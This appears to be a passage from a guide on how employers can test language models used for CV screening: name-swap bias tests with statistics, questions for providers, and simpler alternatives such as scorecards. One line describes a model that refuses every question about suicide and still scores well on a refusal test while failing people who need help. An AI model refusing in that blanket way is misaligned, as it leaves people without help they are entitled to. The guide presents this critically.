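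Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the employer needs a control. Suppose it runs 1,000 old CVs through the model twice without changing them, and 50 people get an interview in only one of the two runs, 25 in each. It then runs every CV once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The result changes for 60 people, of whom 40 get an interview only with the man's name and 20 only with the woman's.

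Many of these 60 changes are probably due to chance, but chance alone should favour men and women about equally. The difference is 20, with a 95% interval of

20 ± 1.96 × √60 = 5 to 35

This is good evidence that the name affects who gets an interview, but it doesn't show which of the 60 people the name affected. To find that out, the employer would have to run each version of their CVs many times.

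Other questions have to go to the provider:

- **Which version is this?** The employer's tests apply only to the version it tested, so it needs notice before the provider changes the model.
- **Is the visible reasoning complete?** The interface may show only a summary.
- **How did the provider test the model on similar work?** The answer should include the settings and the statistical uncertainty.
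- **What did any internal audit look for?** A search for deception says little about bias against older applicants.
- **Can an independent expert have confidential access?** The employer may need this if an applicant takes it to court.

A good test result isn't enough without details of the test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with the order of the answer options. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a test of refusals while failing people who need help. Similarly, a model that gives every applicant a 5 would pass the test with men's and women's names but be useless for choosing whom to interview.

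If the provider won't answer, the employer can follow the ICO's advice to buyers and choose another product. A model with downloadable weights would let the employer, or a specialist it hires, use probes and activation patching, although access to the weights wouldn't fully explain a score. Rystrøm and colleagues note that public bodies can also use such models to process sensitive data that they couldn't give to a proprietary service.

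### When to use another kind of model

For the warehouse jobs, the employer may not need a language model. If the main requirements are a forklift licence, two years' experience and availability at night, the employer can ask about them on an application form and add up the answers with a scorecard. To compare the two systems, the employer could have managers assess 300 past applications without seeing either system's scores. If the language model's assessments match the managers' on 246 applications and the scorecard's match on 243, the difference of three is far too small to justify the opaque model.

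A scorecard can be unfair too. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a readable rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which could disadvantage women who took maternity leave. A scorecard that deducts points for career gaps might also disadvantage them, but the employer could see that rule and delete it.

Sometimes the need for an explanation rules out a language model, however accurate it is. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where opacity can be a legal barrier to using a model.

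The case for using a language model is stronger when the text itself is the evidence, as with writing samples from applicants for a journalism job. No scorecard can judge those well, so the realistic alternative is a human reader. The employer could compare the model's choices with those of several editors and use the model only to pick applicants with strong samples for early interviews. Editors would read all the other samples before anyone was rejected.
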